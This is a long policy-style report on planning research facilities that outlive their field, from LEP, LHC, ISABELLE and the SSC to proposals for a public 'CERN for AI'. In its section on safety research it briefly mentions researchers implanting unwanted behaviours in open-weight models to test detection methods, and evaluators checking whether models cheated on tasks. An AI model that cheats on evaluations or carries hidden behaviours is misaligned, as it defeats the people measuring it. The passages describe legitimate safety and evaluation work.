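# Planning Shared Research Facilities That Change Slower Than Their Field, from Colliders to Public AI Compute

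## What a shared research facility is, and which parts of it go out of date

A shared research facility is an installation too expensive for one research group, so governments or several institutions pay for it together and many users divide its time. Familiar examples are colliders (machines that accelerate two beams of particles and make them collide), large telescopes and supercomputers. The UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, uses a wider category in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026). Its definition of research infrastructure covers any facilities, resources and services that people use for research, so a store of blood samples and a polar ship both count. Unlike a well-equipped university laboratory, all of these serve people from outside, so they need an allocation, the procedure that decides who gets time and how much, and engineers to help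 visitors who have never seen the machine before.

These facilities often operate for several decades, according to the OECD's *Research infrastructure*. The European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures (ESFRI) sets priorities for the next 10 to 20 years, according to the European Commission's *What are Research Infrastructures?* The science can change direction several times in such a period, so planners have to decide how to handle those changes before construction begins.

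### From proposal to closure

The *Research Infrastructure Guide* (2025) from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, divides the life of a large facility into five stages. In the development stage, scientists propose and debate ideas until they reach a broad consensus. This stage alone can last ten years or more. The design stage has three phases, and NSF reviews the project in each. Construction starts only after the National Science Board, which governs NSF, authorises it. The last two stages are operations and disposition, when NSF closes the facility or passes it on.

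*Life cycle of a Research Infrastructure*, a handbook chapter from the central European laboratory consortium CERIC-ERIC, divides the life cycle a little differently, into six phases. According to the chapter, an early cost estimate can be off by almost 100%. The detailed technical design then takes about a tenth of the resources that construction will need. After that, some projects enter a "vacuum" in which their preparatory grant has ended and no government is ready to commit.

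Construction can take less time than the planning before it. ESFRI (2018) gives the planned timetable for a small Spanish-led energy facility with a capital value of €7 million. Design was to run from 2010 to 2012, preparation until 2016, and a transition through 2017 and 2018, with construction starting in 2018 and the facility opening in 2020. The scientific case was eight years old when construction was due to start.

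A facility's building cost covers everything up to opening day, while its running cost recurs every year and pays for electricity, staff, maintenance and help for visiting users. The Government of Canada (2014) found in an evaluation that yearly operating costs range from 10% to 30% of total project cost, but warned that comparable definitions are hard to find. At those rates, running a facility for three to ten years costs as much as building it. Announced totals can combine the two. For example, the estimate of up to £750 million for the UK's next national supercomputer covers building it and operating it for five years. NSF's construction account, by contrast, cannot pay for design or operations, and the division that sponsors a project has to pay the running cost, and eventually the cost of disposal, from its own budget.

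Replacement equipment does not fit neatly into either category. CERIC-ERIC (2018) classes it as investment, but notes that planners may not know at the outset how long experimental equipment will stay useful, so they struggle to schedule the reinvestment. The full financial period is 5 to 25 years, and CERIC-ERIC considers it impossible to secure the money for all of it in advance. Funders therefore commit one phase at a time, and can easily leave out a replacement that has no date.

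### Four things that age

Equipment can wear out, or it can become obsolete, meaning that it still works but something better exists or the research question has changed. Maintenance fixes wear but not obsolescence. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which operates some of the UK's largest research sites, estimates that it would need £360 million to bring its worn estate back to an acceptable condition. An example of obsolescence is ARCHER2, the national supercomputer, which the National Audit Office judges less able to support world-leading research because its performance has declined relative to other supercomputers.

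Obsolescence reaches four parts of a facility at different speeds.

The working equipment is the part of a facility that measures or calculates, such as the magnets and detectors in a collider, the cameras on a telescope, or the processors in a supercomputer. In computing, people buy it in machine generations, each a single supercomputer or set of chips that is installed and retired together.

A facility's housing is its building, tunnel or dome, along with the power, cooling and network connections. It can outlast several sets of equipment. CERIC-ERIC treats installing new instruments in the old buildings, and running them from the old power plant, as a normal way to prolong the life of a facility that is no longer competitive.

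The scientific question a facility serves can also change. NSF wants candidate projects to serve needs that "will persist well beyond the often-lengthy processes" of development and design, which is hard to do when those processes can take a decade. But a change in the question can also help a facility. The planners of the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, a ring in Grenoble that produces intense X-rays, predicted only a few of its future user communities in their 1987 founding report, and CERIC-ERIC cites protein imaging as an unplanned use that can come to dominate such a machine.

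The last parts of a facility are its staff's skills and its software. They are easy to forget because they don't appear on a floor plan, but a major upgrade depends on whether management can retrain the technical and research staff.

Rough typical lifetimes look like this:

| | Collider | Telescope | Supercomputing centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working equipment | 15 years | 10 years | 3–5 years |
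| Housing | 50 years | 50 years | 25 years |
| Scientific question | 25 years | 10 years | 20 years for climate, 1–2 for AI |
| Skills and software | 15 years | 10 years | 3–5 years |

The 3–5 years is CERIC-ERIC's figure for the hardware and software of facilities that exist mainly as computers and networks. The other figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, which a few well-known histories help pin down. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, dug the tunnel of its present collider in the 1980s for an earlier machine, which ran for eleven years. Physicists were planning the present collider by the mid-1980s, with the Higgs boson among its main targets, and found the particle in 2012. Astronomers have used the Hale Telescope in California since the late 1940s with a succession of cameras, and American astronomers redo their list of priorities every ten years. The bottom row is the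 least certain because it assumes that skills last about as long as the equipment people learned them on. That is probably too pessimistic for colliders, where physicists keep analysis software in use for decades.

The right-hand column stands out. A collider's equipment and its research question change at broadly similar speeds, so one big decision every couple of decades can serve both. At a supercomputing centre that does AI work, the building lasts several times longer than the chips, and the research question may not last as long as the chips.

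### Public AI compute and evaluation facilities

Public AI compute is computing capacity for AI work that a government funds and researchers can apply to use. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, sorts public computing schemes into four families. Some governments run general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does. Others build specifically for AI, like the UK's AI Research Resource. India's Open Cloud Compute and China's municipal data centres spread capacity over many smaller sites, and India also gives out vouchers for commercial services. The study also divides a computing system into hardware, software and infrastructure, which correspond closely to equipment, software and housing in this report. These layers depend on each other. AI chips are processors for training or running AI models, usually graphics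 processors (GPUs). Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so when a centre chooses a chip supplier it also chooses which skills its staff will learn.

One group of users does safety research, which means studying whether AI systems behave as intended, how to make them do so, and how to detect when they do not. They use a large computer for roughly three things.

They retrain open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, on chosen examples. They might do this to remove an unwanted behavior, or to add one and see whether a colleague's method detects it. They also examine models' internals by recording the numbers a model computes as it runs and looking for patterns that match, say, a false statement. This requires the parameters, so researchers normally can't do it with models that a company offers only over the internet. Finally, they run the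 same model through hundreds of tasks many times over, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

An evaluation facility serves mainly the last of these. It consists of the staff, test sets, software, secure computers and model access that a body needs to measure what AI models can do and how they behave. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable at a given time), shows what the work involves. One evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. These should in theory finish in about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The delay comes from staff work rather than computing, because staff have to arrange access, find the setup that brings out the model's abilities, repair broken tasks, and check by hand whether the model cheated.

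### Counting the doublings

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of how much can change while a facility is under construction. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually one half. Despite its name, it does not measure how long the system can work alone.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is

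p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t)))

where *a* and *b* come from the data. The 50% time horizon is the *t* at which this equals one half, that is, log t = a/b. A two-hour horizon does not mean a coin toss on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

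Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the horizon of frontier models doubled every four months in METR's original plot. In its November 2026 update, METR found some abilities still growing exponentially. At that four-month rate, the horizon would double six times during a 24-month build, a 64-fold increase. Sixty-four times GPT-5's horizon is about 146 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time human work.

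The reliability of the 64-fold figure depends mostly on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and about 196 days over its whole record, which give factors of roughly 48 and 13 for the same two years. The choice of period matters much more than the statistical method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, with one plausible systematic error shifting them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The calculation is also not a usable forecast over a whole planning process. Ten years at a four-month doubling time is 30 doublings, which, starting from GPT-5's horizon, would have AI completing tasks of more than a million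 working years. Such a result shows only that planners don't know what the field will look like at the end of the process.

A horizon 64 times longer also doesn't mean the models are 64 times better. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to using the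 horizon as a measure of ordinary work, but it matters less here, because a planner would face much the same difficulty if the models changed only tenfold during the build.

The more important limit is that the calculation covers only models, and a facility's computers do not become useless when models improve. On opening day the chips will perform as many calculations per second as the contract promised, and they will run new open-weight models as well as old ones, provided the new ones fit in memory. Chips become obsolete at their own rate, which researchers measure separately. But a change in models on that scale does upset the plan, including which experiments the designers had in mind, how long each test runs, and whether the tests are still hard enough to challenge the models. This affects an evaluation facility sooner than a computing centre, because METR's method needs people to do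 the tasks first, and paying several of them to spend weeks on each one gets expensive.

### Five views and four questions

Planners and their critics have five broad answers to this mismatch.

- Commit early to one large machine, because some research is impossible without it and a late start costs more than an imperfect design.
- Build housing that lasts and replace what is inside.
- Buy late, in stages, and replace often, so that each purchase reflects what the field needs at the time.
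- Rent capacity instead of owning it, and leave the supplier with the ageing chips.
- Put the money into tests, staff and access to models, on the grounds that these are scarcer than computing.

They disagree on four questions of fact. The first is how fast AI chips lose their value for research. If they lose it slowly, buying early is a smaller mistake and renting looks expensive. The second is whether safety research needs the largest machines. If smaller models can answer most of the questions, the case for a single big machine is weak. The third is whether public bodies can build quickly enough, because buying late and replacing often doesn't work for an agency that takes four years over each purchase. The fourth is how a facility changes course when the scientific questions change, and whether a durable building makes that easier or limits its owners to the kind of work they designed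 it for.

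## First view: commit early to one large machine

One response to a field that moves faster than its facilities is to build anyway and fix the size and budget at the start. Supporters of this view argue mostly from particle physics. Some experiments are impossible below a certain size, so several small machines can't replace a large one. Researchers and foreign governments join a project once its owners have committed to finishing it. A project that keeps changing its design also loses years, during which rivals catch up and finance ministers are replaced.

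The history of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where physicists found the Higgs boson, supports all of this to some degree. But in the same period the United States committed to two colliders, ISABELLE and the Superconducting Super Collider, and finished neither. Those failures are as relevant as the LHC to proposals for a "CERN for AI".

### What only a large machine can do

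A collider turns the energy of its beams into new particles, so it cannot make a particle that needs more energy than the beams supply. Physicists give masses and energies in electronvolts, where 1 GeV is a billion electronvolts and 1 TeV is a trillion. CERN's previous collider, LEP, collided electrons with their antiparticles. It would have made a Higgs boson together with a Z particle, which takes up 91 GeV. In its last year LEP ran at about 206 GeV, leaving about 115 GeV for the Higgs boson.

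In the summer of 2000, shortly before CERN planned to shut LEP down, one experiment recorded three collisions that looked like a Higgs boson of 114 GeV, at the edge of the machine's range. The experimenters asked for another year. Luciano Maiani, then CERN's director general, tells the story in an interview, *The LHC Timeline* (2017). The evidence was just under three standard deviations, and physicists require five to announce a discovery. Maiani reckoned that closing the gap would take four or five years of running. Even one year would cost 120 million Swiss francs, because CERN would have to pay the contractors on the LHC's new tunnels to stand idle. So CERN shut LEP down. The LHC later searched the whole range of possible masses in about a year and found the particle at 125 GeV, where LEP could not have produced it however long it ran.

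The limit was not absolute. The Italian company Ansaldo had earlier offered CERN extra accelerating equipment that would have raised LEP's energy by about 30 GeV, enough on paper to make a 125 GeV Higgs boson. Maiani mentions a price of 15 million francs. His predecessor, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, declined because he had no money for it. Maiani thinks this was right, since CERN could hardly press governments to upgrade a machine near its end while asking them to pay for the LHC. Still, committing to the LHC may have ruled out a much cheaper way to get its most famous result, the discovery of the Higgs.

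More collisions can also make up for some missing energy. Protons consist of smaller parts, and a collision usually involves one part from each proton, carrying only a fraction of its energy. Maiani's rule of thumb is that a proton collider can discover particles up to about a quarter of the energy of one beam. That gives 5 TeV for the Superconducting Super Collider, at 20 TeV per beam, and a little under 2 TeV for the LHC, at 7 TeV per beam. But a few parts carry far more energy than average, and a machine with a hundred times as many collisions will produce enough collisions involving these parts to reach 2.5 to 3 TeV. Carlo Rubbia, who ran CERN in the early 1990s, used this calculation to persuade European physicists that the LHC was still worth building. Maiani was not entirely convinced, because the Americans could have raised their collision rate later, while CERN could not easily have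 raised its energy.

The machine's size was negotiable only within limits set by the physics. Theory put the heaviest possible Higgs boson at about 800 GeV, and the designers of the LHC's two main detectors took that as their requirement. They knew in the early 1990s roughly what it would take to settle whether the Higgs existed, and that had not changed when the machine opened.

### How CERN got the LHC approved

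Physicists launched the project at a workshop in Lausanne in 1984. A year later the CERN engineer Giorgio Brianti designed a magnet that holds two proton beams in a single structure, which let a proton collider fit into LEP's narrow tunnel. Maiani thinks this design had all the essentials of the machine CERN eventually built, although engineers later changed details such as the length of the magnets. Nobody started the design over in the 23 years between Brianti's magnet and the first beam, which is decent evidence for keeping a design stable.

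In December 1991, delegates of CERN's member states agreed unanimously that the LHC was the right next machine and asked for a full proposal in two years (CERN 1993). Llewellyn Smith presented it in December 1993, two months after the US Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider. The cancellation removed the LHC's main rival, but it also led several governments to ask why they should pay for something the Americans had given up. At the CERN Council's June 1994 meeting, Germany and the United Kingdom withheld formal approval. Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, shows that they were holding out for a special contribution from France and Switzerland, where the laboratory stands.

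Llewellyn Smith and his project leader, Lyn Evans, got around this by proposing to install only two thirds of the magnets at first. The Council approved the plan in December 1994, and CERN (1994) announced it as a "20-year commitment". The collider would open in 2004 at 10 TeV and reach 14 TeV in 2008, on a constant budget with no outside money. The Council would review progress before the end of 1997 and could go straight to the full machine if other countries had promised enough by then.

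Many people thought the two-thirds version could not be built because its cooling system would be too complicated. Maiani regarded it as a temporary solution. It served to get a decision, which gave CERN something firm to offer partners. Germany had set a precedent with HERA, an electron–proton collider at the DESY laboratory. As *Particle Physics in International Collaboration* describes, Germany announced that it would definitely build HERA and invited others to join, and Italy then built 3 kilometres of the collider's superconducting magnets.

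At CERN the method worked within three years. Japan promised 300 million francs and suggested that CERN spend it in Japan, and Japanese companies got orders for superconducting cable. Canada, India and Russia signed agreements. The United States promised $500 million, partly because an American committee had noticed that federal budget plans still included the increase planned for the cancelled collider. In December 1996 the Council approved building the full machine in one stage.

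Researchers began joining the LHC effort well before its approval in 1994. About 500 physicists attended a workshop on it in Aachen in 1990, and the groups behind its detectors submitted their plans in 1992. They joined because they expected the machine to be approved, and Maiani recalls that their detector research, most of it done in national institutes, added momentum for the approval.

### What the commitment cost CERN

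Germany was short of money after reunification, and in 1996 it asked to cut its payments to CERN by 8.5% for two years and 9.3% after that. Other members wanted the same reduction. The Council approved a general cut, worth 600 to 700 million francs over the construction period, at the same meeting where it approved the full machine. Maiani says essentially everybody immediately forgot about the cut. Under CERN's rules, a budget recommendation had since 1994 needed a majority of states that together paid 70% of the budget. Germany paid 22.5%, so it could not block a budget alone, though it could with one other large contributor.

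The effects of the cut became clear in September 2001, when Maiani asked for a complete estimate of the cost to finish. The estimate exceeded the budget of 2.6 billion francs by 850 million, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). The machine accounted for 480 million of that, an overrun of 18%. Much of the rest was for items that CERN had never costed, including 150 million for computing. Managers had also practised what Maiani calls "planning for success", in which a group that asked for 100 got 80 on the official list and had to find the difference itself.

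CERN covered the shortfall largely by cutting its other work. *Recipe for LHC Success* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that CERN delayed the opening to 2007, planned to run its older accelerators less and shut them for at least a year from 2005, and cut research on future colliders to a minimum. Michel Spiro, a French physicist who had just joined the laboratory's scientific policy committee, found it "a bit frightening" that such a creative place would do only one thing until 2010.

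Then, according to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*, a faulty connection between magnets damaged 600 metres of the machine nine days after it started up in September 2008. Research began in March 2010, six years after the date in the 1994 plan. None of these delays did lasting harm to the science, because nobody else could do the experiment. The only competitor was the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago, and Evans correctly judged in 2000 that its collision rate was too low to beat the LHC to the Higgs boson.

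### ISABELLE, 1971 to 1983

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island had no such protection. They conceived ISABELLE, a proton–proton collider, in 1971. Its main purpose was to find the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force. The High-Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP), which advises the US Department of Energy, endorsed the project in 1974 and 1975. In 1977 it made ISABELLE the top priority and asked for the energy to be doubled from 200 to 400 GeV per beam. Brookhaven broke ground in 1978.

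For a ring of a given size, the magnetic field that steers the protons has to rise in step with their energy. Brookhaven chose superconducting magnets, whose coils carry large currents without resistance as long as they stay within a few degrees of absolute zero. If one spot on a coil warms up and regains its resistance, the current heats it further, and the heat spreads along the wire until the whole coil quickly stops superconducting, which engineers call a quench. Willen (2017), in *Building Magnets at Brookhaven National Laboratory*, gives movement of the wire as the usual cause. The magnet's field pushes hard on its coils, and at such low temperatures the friction from a tiny slip gives off enough heat to start a quench.

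A new magnet often "trains", quenching several times at successively higher currents as its wires settle. A good magnet eventually reaches its wire's current limit, but a bad one plateaus below it. ISABELLE's production magnets quenched before they reached the field the machine needed. Management made the problem worse. *Quenched! The ISABELLE saga, II* (Crease, 2005) describes a laboratory administration that at first failed to act forcefully, conflicts with Fermilab, and a series of missed chances. The physicist Robert Palmer eventually made a working magnet with Brookhaven's existing tools and techniques, which suggests that the original design was at fault and that the laboratory could have fixed it sooner.

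By late 1983, eight of the new magnets had met every requirement, the tunnel was complete, and the largest helium refrigerator in the world was running. But earlier that year, physicists at CERN had found the W and Z bosons by colliding protons with antiprotons in an existing accelerator.

In the summer of 1983 a HEPAP subpanel led by Stanley Wojcicki of Stanford considered what the United States should build next. Physics Today's *Panel says* (1983) reports that all 17 members gave first place to a much larger collider, with 10 to 20 TeV in each beam. They split 9 to 8 on whether to stop ISABELLE, then voted 10 to 7 to stop it after more debate. Physics Today's *DOE answers to Congress as it officially kills Brookhaven CBA* (Colliding Beam Accelerator, ISABELLE's later name) gives Wojcicki's reasons for stopping it. He argued that two other American machines and LEP were further along and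 would leave ISABELLE little to discover. He also argued that building it might interfere with the larger collider, without which American physicists would run out of leading research by the 1990s.

The subpanel may have had less power than its members believed. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, later said he had made the decision himself and had won the White House budget office's support beforehand. *The ’80s-era transition in US science project politics* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, suggests this was probably not enough. Congress had recently refused most of the money for another project Keyworth backed, because scientists had not agreed on it, so the subpanel's vote probably mattered because it showed that physicists would accept the loss.

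William Carney, the congressman for Brookhaven's district, raised the taxpayer's objection at the hearing that October. Congress had spent $200 million on ISABELLE because physicists had asked for it. Now they wanted to drop it for a machine that had no site or leader and, by his account, might cost $2 billion or $8 billion. He relented after the Department of Energy promised to protect jobs at the laboratory, which later built a heavy-ion collider in the empty tunnel.

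ISABELLE was obsolete in the strict sense, because by the time its equipment worked, its main question already had an answer. HEPAP had backed the project in five separate years, which weakens the argument a supporter of early commitment might make that the government gave up too soon. The more damaging mistake was to commit to an energy and a construction date before anyone had a magnet that could be mass-produced. CERN waited until it had a full-scale magnet before committing to the LHC. The first one, 11 metres long, arrived in Geneva just before the Council's vote in December 1994, and Maiani thinks it resolved German doubts about whether the two-beam design would work.

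### The Superconducting Super Collider

The larger machine became the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), with 20 TeV in each beam and a ring 53 miles around. *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society, traces its estimated cost. The Department of Energy told President Reagan in 1987 that it would cost about $4.4 billion, and soon raised this to $5.3 billion to include detectors. By early 1993 the estimate had passed $10 billion, and a review that year raised it to $11.5 billion. Congress cancelled the project that October, with the House voting 283 to 143. By then about $2 billion had been spent and 30 kilometres of tunnel had been dug in Texas.

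Obsolescence explains almost none of this. The Higgs boson was still undiscovered, and physicists found it 19 years later using a machine with about a third of the SSC's planned energy. No rival had overtaken the SSC, and its magnets did not fail as ISABELLE's had. The designers did widen the magnets' bore from 40 to 50 millimetres, which gives a more uniform field, but new physics did not prompt the change.

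Cost explains more. *How much is too much?* (Ge and Lu, 2026) compares each collider's budget with the GDP of the countries that paid for it. The SSC's original budget was 0.0906% of American GDP, and the LHC's was 0.0272% of the combined GDP of CERN's members. The SSC's cost later grew, and the 1993 estimate was nearer 0.17% of that year's GDP. The LHC's share was smaller partly because CERN already owned a tunnel and a laboratory. Maiani thinks the Department of Energy's big mistake was to start on open land in Texas when it could have built at Fermilab.

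But the LHC also ran far over budget and survived, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. The SSC's highest bills came due just as a recession and a new administration had made cutting the deficit the first priority. It was competing for money with the space station, which Congress liked better, and congressional investigators criticised its management. Physicists in other fields resented it, and the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson argued publicly that particle physics had almost no relevance to the rest of science. The site competition also hurt the project. It drew 43 bids, many of which cost over $1 million to prepare, and congressional interest faded as soon as the other states lost to Texas.

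The SSC had few foreign partners to defend it. Herwig Schopper, a former CERN director general, recalled going to Washington to discuss a European share of $100 to $200 million and learning that Europe was expected only to send the money. In his AIP interview, *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (2010), Llewellyn Smith recalls a leading American physicist telling him in 1984 that a joint world machine was pointless, since the United States could double its own budget and international bureaucracy would consume much of what partners added. Maiani says Japan, which had committed to the SSC, learned of its cancellation from the newspapers.

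According to the first view, a firm commitment attracts partners, and CERN's experience supports this. The American commitment was early and public, but it depended on repeated votes in Congress (an attempt to cancel the project in 1991 failed, 165 to 251), and the terms gave other countries little reason to join. CERN's members had signed a treaty, and none of them could end the project alone.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

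In *The European Commission is playing with words* (February 2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a European association of AI laboratories, list six features that they think made CERN succeed. The one they most want to copy is its treaty, which provides legitimacy and stable money. CERN also takes only public funds and is independent of industry and of any single government. Each member state sends a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body. Its funding can outlast political cycles by decades, it concentrates people and equipment in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back home. The European Commission has described its planned AI supercomputers and a set of research grants as "akin to a CERN for AI", but Hoos and Irgens reply that none of these have the six features. Their article is about institutions and doesn't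 say how large the machine should be.

The most detailed proposal for the machine comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which published a first report in 2024 and an institutional blueprint in 2025. The first report, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed that the European Union buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and put them on at most five campuses with fast connections. The eight supercomputers that the EU shared at the time held about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them older. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which the Centre has elsewhere compared to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

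| Item | Cost over three years (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Superchips | 13 |
| Connections between them | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| 3,000 staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Other operations | 1 |

Only about a fifth of the money would buy housing. Well over half would buy chips and the connections between them, which age fastest.

The report gives three reasons for the scale. AI models improve with more computing whatever the method, so any promising idea will eventually need a great deal of it. Researchers leave universities for companies because they want to test ideas on large machines. A laboratory pursuing several lines of research at once needs more computing than one pursuing a single line. The proposed laboratory's mission would be to make AI trustworthy, which Juijn and colleagues call an unsolved scientific problem. They suggest three to ten programmes on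 neglected approaches, such as building systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour or studying the hidden patterns inside models.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds a blueprint for organising the institution. Programme directors would fund outside groups, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work. The institution would be an EU Joint Undertaking, a legal form in which the Union runs a project with partners. Companies would provide part of the money, which Hoos and Irgens would not allow.

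Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project. It would first secure its chips and data centres against theft, then work out how to make very capable AI safe, and only then build it. The project would have to be far ahead of the field, so that it could stop to solve a safety problem without a small competitor that cuts corners catching up. Brundage acknowledges the difficulties and says the idea needs a much more detailed plan before companies and governments would have reason to join.

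### How the 2026 target fared

Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips as the number needed "to be competitive" with the leading companies by 2026. That number looked modest even in 2024, because according to their report Google had ordered at least 400,000 of the same superchips, on top of millions of processors of its own design.

Within months it looked smaller still. A week before the blueprint appeared in 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture to invest $100 billion in American data centres, and Microsoft's chief executive had said that the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. At the Centre's prices, a superchip costs about €122,000, including its share of connections and buildings. With $80 billion, Microsoft could buy roughly 600,000 of them in one year, three times as many as Europe would own after three years.

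This comparison has limits. Much of Microsoft's spending serves customers rather than research, and Petropoulos and colleagues pointed out that Stargate had not yet secured its funding. The announcements also date from the start of 2025, so they only roughly indicate what the companies were running by late 2026. But after any plausible correction, 200,000 superchips would still not match the largest companies.

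The blueprint's answer was that money matters less than it used to, and its example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model with relatively few resources. The Centre for Future Generations itself later wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency gains had still needed billion-dollar infrastructure comparable to that of Western laboratories, which weakens the example considerably.

The timetable proved less accurate than the number. Two members of the team, Reddel and Pataki, had warned in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up and that the price would rise the longer it waited. The cost estimate assumed a start in 2025, but in February 2026 Hoos and Irgens wrote that the Commission had still created nothing resembling a CERN for AI. 2026 had therefore begun without an institution to buy the chips.

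At least one co-author has since changed position. In a comment under an essay on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about European economic policy, they wrote that they had "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. Citing a May 2026 US government evaluation, they argued that Chinese open-weight models are falling further behind the best closed ones. They added that a shortage of computing may be part of the reason, and that Europe should probably build more computing capacity anyway.

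CERN could set the size of the LHC years in advance because the mass of the Higgs boson would not change. The Centre's size was based on how much compute other companies were expected to own, and those companies kept buying more. To be competitive when it opens, a public laboratory has to predict its rivals' budgets over the whole construction period and persuade governments to match them.

### Whether a safety laboratory has to compete

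One reply is that a laboratory for safety research doesn't need to match anyone. Juijn and colleagues partly make this argument themselves. They advise Europe not to try to beat American companies at the current approach to AI development, because those companies have more experience and will continue to have better infrastructure. Reddel and Pataki cite a RAND analysis to argue that the leading companies put far more into capability than into safety, so a public institution could quickly overtake them on safety. On this view, the laboratory should be judged by whether its methods work, and it can pass that test with a smaller computer than OpenAI's.

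This reply doesn't work for Brundage's plan, which relies on the project that finds a safety problem being far enough ahead to pause and solve it. A laboratory several steps behind could discover and publish the same problem, but it couldn't make the leaders slow down. It would depend on regulators, or on companies choosing to adopt its methods. That is a real loss, but any realistic European project may have to accept it, because the lead Brundage wants would require the main American companies to join.

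The reply works better for the Centre's version, but it removes the reason for the size. If the laboratory need not compete, 200,000 superchips is an arbitrary number, and the planners would have to work out the size again from a list of experiments. That could lead to a smaller machine. According to a footnote in the first report, each campus of 40,000 superchips, a fifth of the total, could train models to match those the leading companies had in development in 2024. At the Centre's prices, such a campus would cost about €5 billion to build and equip. Safety research might need even fewer chips, or much larger models, depending on how well results from smaller models carry over to larger ones. If the work needs access to companies' own models more than it needs chips, a body of inspectors may be a better use of the money.

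Juijn and colleagues also say that if Europe turns out to be too late, it can recover most of the investment by renting the chips to companies and academics who are short of them. Particle physicists never had that option, because there is no rental market for a partly built collider. A multimillionaire bought the SSC's site in 2006 to put a data centre there, but he died months later, and the tunnels are still empty. AI chips should be easier to rent out, provided they arrive before customers have moved on to the next generation of machines.

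## Second view: build housing that lasts and replace what is inside

The tunnels in Texas never held a machine, but several other collider tunnels have outlasted the machines they were built for. Supporters of the second view would plan for this by spending heavily once on the parts of a facility that last for decades and expecting to replace everything inside several times as the science changes.

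Old and new parts then have to fit together at what engineers call an interface, the agreed dimensions and limits where two parts meet. A wall socket's shape and voltage, for example, stay the same for decades, so people can buy a new lamp without rewiring the house. In a collider, the interface includes the width of the tunnel and the points where older accelerators feed in the beam. In a computing hall, it includes the voltage at each cabinet and the temperature of the cooling water. The owner has to fix these limits before knowing what later equipment will need. The next machine won't fit if the limits are too tight, but overly generous limits mean the owner has paid for room that nobody uses.

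### Second machines in old tunnels

CERN planned for a second machine before it dug the LEP tunnel. According to CERN Courier's *LHC milestones* (2008), which reprints reports from the 1980s, LEP's designers put the beam only 80 centimetres above the floor to leave space for another collider on top.

The length of the ring was more contentious. *From LEP to LHC*, Schopper's talk for Lyn Evans's retirement, describes how he settled it with Emilio Picasso, who led LEP's construction. In March 1981 John Adams, a former head of CERN, wrote to Schopper urging a 22-kilometre ring, which was enough for LEP's own physics. The planned 27-kilometre ring would run partly under the Jura mountains, and Adams expected delays, overspending and trouble with the French authorities. Schopper and Picasso kept the 27 kilometres, without consulting a committee, so that a later proton collider could reach the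 highest possible energy. They cut the stretch under the mountains from 8 kilometres to 3, but water still got into the tunnel and delayed the project by about a year.

A retirement talk can make an old decision look more far-sighted than it was. The larger ring also helped LEP, because electrons radiate less energy on a gentler curve. But the low beam supports Schopper's account, since there was little reason to place it low unless somebody expected a second machine.

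The LHC's designers then had to accept a tunnel that was the wrong shape for a proton machine. Evans and Bryant (2008), in *LHC Machine*, explain that LEP needed long straight sections for the equipment that replaced the energy its electrons lost. Protons lose very little, so a purpose-built proton ring would have had shorter straights and longer curves. At 3.7 metres across, the tunnel was also too narrow for two separate rings of magnets, so CERN used Brianti's two-beam design. John Blewett of Brookhaven had proposed the idea in 1971 to save money, and Europhysics News (1992) put the saving at around 30%. However, the two beams' magnetic fields affect each other, which makes the machine less flexible, so the SSC's designers chose separate rings. CERN also had to dig new caverns for the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS.

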